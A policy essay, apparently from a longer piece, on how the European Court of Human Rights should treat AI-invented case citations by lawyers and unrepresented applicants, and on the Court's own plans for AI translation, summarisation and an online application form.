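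People in his position have little protection from bad advice. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers warns that they may rely on wrong information and have no straightforward way to get redress (Satterthwaite, 2025). AI translation is also less reliable in languages with little digital text.

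The realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no advice at all. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which 49% of respondents had faced a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought advice. AsyLex, a non-profit with staff in Switzerland, uses an AI assistant to reach asylum seekers who struggle to get help in person. The assistant collects their information, creates a case file and drafts complaints to UN bodies. If a rule frightened people away from such tools, some of them would be unable to file a complaint.

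If the government receives notice of the Ukrainian man's application, he will normally need a lawyer. If the President lets him continue without one, his citations will matter more, because he will be arguing the law against government lawyers. Even then, asking him to correct or withdraw a citation to an invented judgment seems a sufficient first response.

### When leniency makes sense

The first argument for leniency is that people can go to Strasbourg only after trying the courts at home, and have nowhere else to go if their application fails. AI can help those who cannot afford a lawyer or do not write English or French well. Strict formal demands can also deny people access to a court, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Xavier Lucas c. France* (2022).

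An arbitrator had ordered Lucas, a French businessman, and his company to pay about €2.7 million. His lawyer asked the Court of Appeal in Douai to annul the award, but filed the request on paper. French law required electronic filing through e-barreau, a platform for lawyers. Its forms had no option for annulling an arbitral award, so the lawyer would have had to label the parties as if this were an ordinary appeal. The Douai court accepted the paper version and annulled the award in 2018. In 2019, France's highest civil court rejected the request because the lawyer had not filed it electronically.

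The Strasbourg judges considered whether the rule was foreseeable, who should bear the consequences of the procedural error, and whether the French court had been excessively formalistic. They accepted that the rule was clear enough and that electronic filing served a good purpose. But they found that the lawyer had not been particularly careless, so it was excessive to make Lucas bear the consequences, and that the French court had ignored the practical obstacles. All seven judges found a violation of the right of access to a court. One of them was Mattias Guyomar, who was President of the Court when it excluded the Romanian lawyer.

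The European Court of Human Rights (2024) reached a similar result in a case about appeals that lacked a formal statement that a paper copy matched the electronic original. The national court could check early on whether the appeals had arrived in time even without the statement, so it went too far by rejecting them without giving the applicants a fair chance to supply the statement later.

These rulings concern national courts. The Convention binds states, and nobody can sue the Strasbourg Court for being too formalistic. The Court would still find it hard to defend treating its own applicants more harshly than it lets France treat litigants.

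*Xavier Lucas* gives careless lawyers very little help, though. The European Court of Human Rights thought it reasonable to expect lawyers to use a digital service, since they have long worked with computers. A lawyer who cites a judgment without looking it up has no plausible legal reason for doing so, as Lucas's lawyer had for filing on paper, and no badly designed form prevents a HUDOC search. The ruling may even hurt careless lawyers' clients, because the judges ruled for Lucas partly because his lawyer had acted sensibly. The 2024 ruling is more useful to these clients, since it supports giving them a chance to correct the document before they lose anything.

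The main argument against leniency is that nearly 60,000 other applications are waiting, and every hour spent on an invented judgment delays them. HUDOC is also free, so poverty does not excuse a failure to search it. This argument is convincing when applied to lawyers. By the rough figures used above for the Registry, looking up 30 citations takes an hour, and reading the judgments properly takes seven and a half hours. The client often pays for that time, but a lawyer can reduce the bill by citing 10 judgments instead of 30.

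Satterthwaite says that AI no longer saves judges time if they have to repeat its work to verify it. The same applies to lawyers. If checking would take as long as doing the research themselves, they have a good reason not to use AI, but if they do use it, they still have to check its work.

Large firms can afford specialist research tools, while poorer lawyers often depend on free or cheap models that may be less accurate. Satterthwaite describes a scheme by the Paris Bar that offers free or subsidised legal AI to lawyers who work alone or in pairs. Laurent Pettiti, who spoke for the French bars at the Council of Europe in May 2026, also wants bars to share the cost of tools. Such help would reduce errors without lowering the standard. A lawyer with a free chatbot can still meet that standard by searching HUDOC.

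The reply is much weaker when the applicant has no lawyer. A Georgian applicant can look up a case number in HUDOC to see whether the case exists, but may be unable to read a judgment available only in English. The Registry's knowledge-sharing platform, which explains the case law by article and theme, is available in Romanian, Turkish and Ukrainian as well as the two official languages, so it helps only some applicants. Even someone who can read the judgment may not understand how broadly it applies.

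It is therefore fair to ask people without a lawyer to confirm that a judgment exists, but not to hold them responsible for misreading it. The Court loses little by being lenient with them, since it can ignore case law that the form never asked for. It should stop being lenient if an applicant knowingly sends a false document or keeps relying on a judgment after learning that it is invented. Clients of careless lawyers deserve the same leniency, but the lawyers themselves deserve it only for an occasional slip.

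### The Registry's own AI

Applicants who are held responsible for their AI output can reasonably ask how the Court uses AI. Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz of the Registry described the Court's AI tools to the Council of Europe drafting group in May 2026.

The Court's translators have been testing neural machine translation since 2022. It drafts quickly and copes with simple texts, but it renders concepts from the case law imprecisely or inconsistently, so a professional still has to revise the draft. The Registry is also testing a chatbot that searches its internal documents on procedure. Veronika Fikfak told the same meeting about a more ambitious plan for a kind of ChatGPT for Convention case law, which would answer legal questions from judges and Registry lawyers. This may be a separate project from the chatbot. It is much riskier, because an invented precedent could end up in a draft judgment.

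An online application form is one of the Court's top priorities. In May the Registry was about to test a prototype internally, and planned to invite bar associations and non-governmental organisations to try it afterwards. The first version will reproduce the paper form. The Registry then wants to add AI gradually, to guide applicants through the form and to translate, summarise and classify their complaints. A Registry lawyer would check the AI's output against the file before a judge saw it.

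Ryngielewicz also set out the Court's principles for AI. It must assist judges without replacing their decisions, and its use must be explainable, traceable and open. The Court does not allow anyone to store its data outside Europe or use it to train outside models, which rules out free chatbots. It also plans to review the performance and risks of its tools regularly.

These principles are sensible, but the planned form shows how much depends on the human check. Suppose software translates and summarises the Ukrainian man's application and leaves out the sentence saying that he complained to a higher court at home. If the Registry's lawyer misses the omission, a single judge may reject the case on the ground that he did not try every remedy there. He will get a covering letter in his own language and a decision in English or French, with largely standardised reasons and no right of appeal.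 Nobody outside the Court could catch the error. The Court issued 22,210 inadmissibility decisions through this procedure in 2024.

Satterthwaite likewise warns that a judge may disregard evidence that a summary plays down. Fikfak adds that translation software often dulls emotional language, which is common in human rights complaints. That could make ill-treatment sound milder than the applicant described it.

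### What applicants should be able to expect from the Court

Fikfak wants the Court to carry out a human rights impact assessment before it introduces such tools. The assessment would explain why a tool suits the Court's purposes, its benefits and risks, and how the Court would reduce those risks and train judges and staff. It would also draw on tests of how lawyers work with the tool's suggestions and whether these change the outcome of cases, because measuring only the time saved would not be enough. Fikfak also wants the Court to publish the assessment, and opposes letting AI predict violations or decide whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded", a common reason for rejecting one.

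Applicants would also learn whether the Court had used AI in their own case, and how. Some scholars go further and argue for a right to challenge automated decisions or opt out of automation. Fikfak points out that the Court would then need several parallel procedures and could lose the time that automation was meant to save. Partly for this reason, Fikfak recommends moving slowly now, before flawed decisions become precedents and people demand that the Court reopen them.

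The Council of Europe already has similar standards for courts. Its commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) published *Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts* in 2025. They give parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI helped to produce, and they require humans to review AI-assisted decisions. Under them, courts should also build in automatic checks of legal citations, with alerts for anything the software cannot match to an official source. Citations from a judge's AI tool would then have to pass the same basic test as those in the Romanian lawyer's observations.

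The guidelines also favour rules requiring parties to disclose their use of AI, with sanctions for hiding it or relying on it too heavily without checking. This is stricter than the Caribbean and Qatari practice, under which parties disclose AI use only if a judge asks.

The guidelines are mainly for national justice systems, and parts of them don't fit the Strasbourg Court well. CEPEJ recommends limiting generative AI to technical support in matters affecting fundamental rights, and nearly every Strasbourg case is such a matter. Translation would probably qualify as technical support, but sorting complaints might not, because how a complaint is categorized can affect what happens to it. CEPEJ also wants the state to pay for harm caused by a court's AI. But no single state runs the Strasbourg Court, and the Council of Europe has immunity from national courts, so an applicant would have no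 obvious body to claim compensation from.

*Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, cites a 2020 resolution by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. The Assembly urged states to keep a register of all AI in the public sector and to carry out transparent human rights impact assessments, at the start and periodically afterwards. The Court may one day judge whether states have used AI lawfully, and it would be in a stronger position if it followed the same practices.

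The Strasbourg Court would need to run its own tests, because it can draw little evidence from national courts. According to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2026), countries still have no systematic way of collecting data on what their judicial AI tools achieve. The EU has also postponed its duty to assess how high-risk AI, potentially including some systems used in courts, affects fundamental rights. That duty will now apply from December 2027 instead of mid-2026.

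Telling applicants about AI should be easy. The Registry's template system produced more than 155,000 letters in 2024, and it could add a sentence saying that software had translated or summarised the application. That would do little for someone who has just received a final decision. Showing applicants the summary in their own language before they submit the online form would help more, because they could correct it. They might notice that the summary left out an appeal, though they could not check the later translation for errors.

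Pettiti asked, on behalf of lawyers, for a clear, reliable and multilingual form, secure handling of documents, and a role for the profession in designing and testing the tools. He wants human supervision of translation software and chatbots, and clear information about their limits. He also wants lawyers to explain to clients how they may use AI in the case and to get informed consent where necessary. With such an explanation, the Romanian lawyer's clients might have been able to ask who was checking the citations.

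He cited *Xavier Lucas* as a warning that the online form must not penalise vulnerable people or small firms with poor technology. Satterthwaite likewise wants states to keep non-digital routes to justice, and notes that about a third of the world's people have no internet access. In Strasbourg, prisoners are most obviously at risk, since they send many of the Court's repetitive complaints and often cannot go online. Ryngielewicz did not say that the form would be compulsory, but if it became so, the Court would need to keep a paper route open for prisoners.
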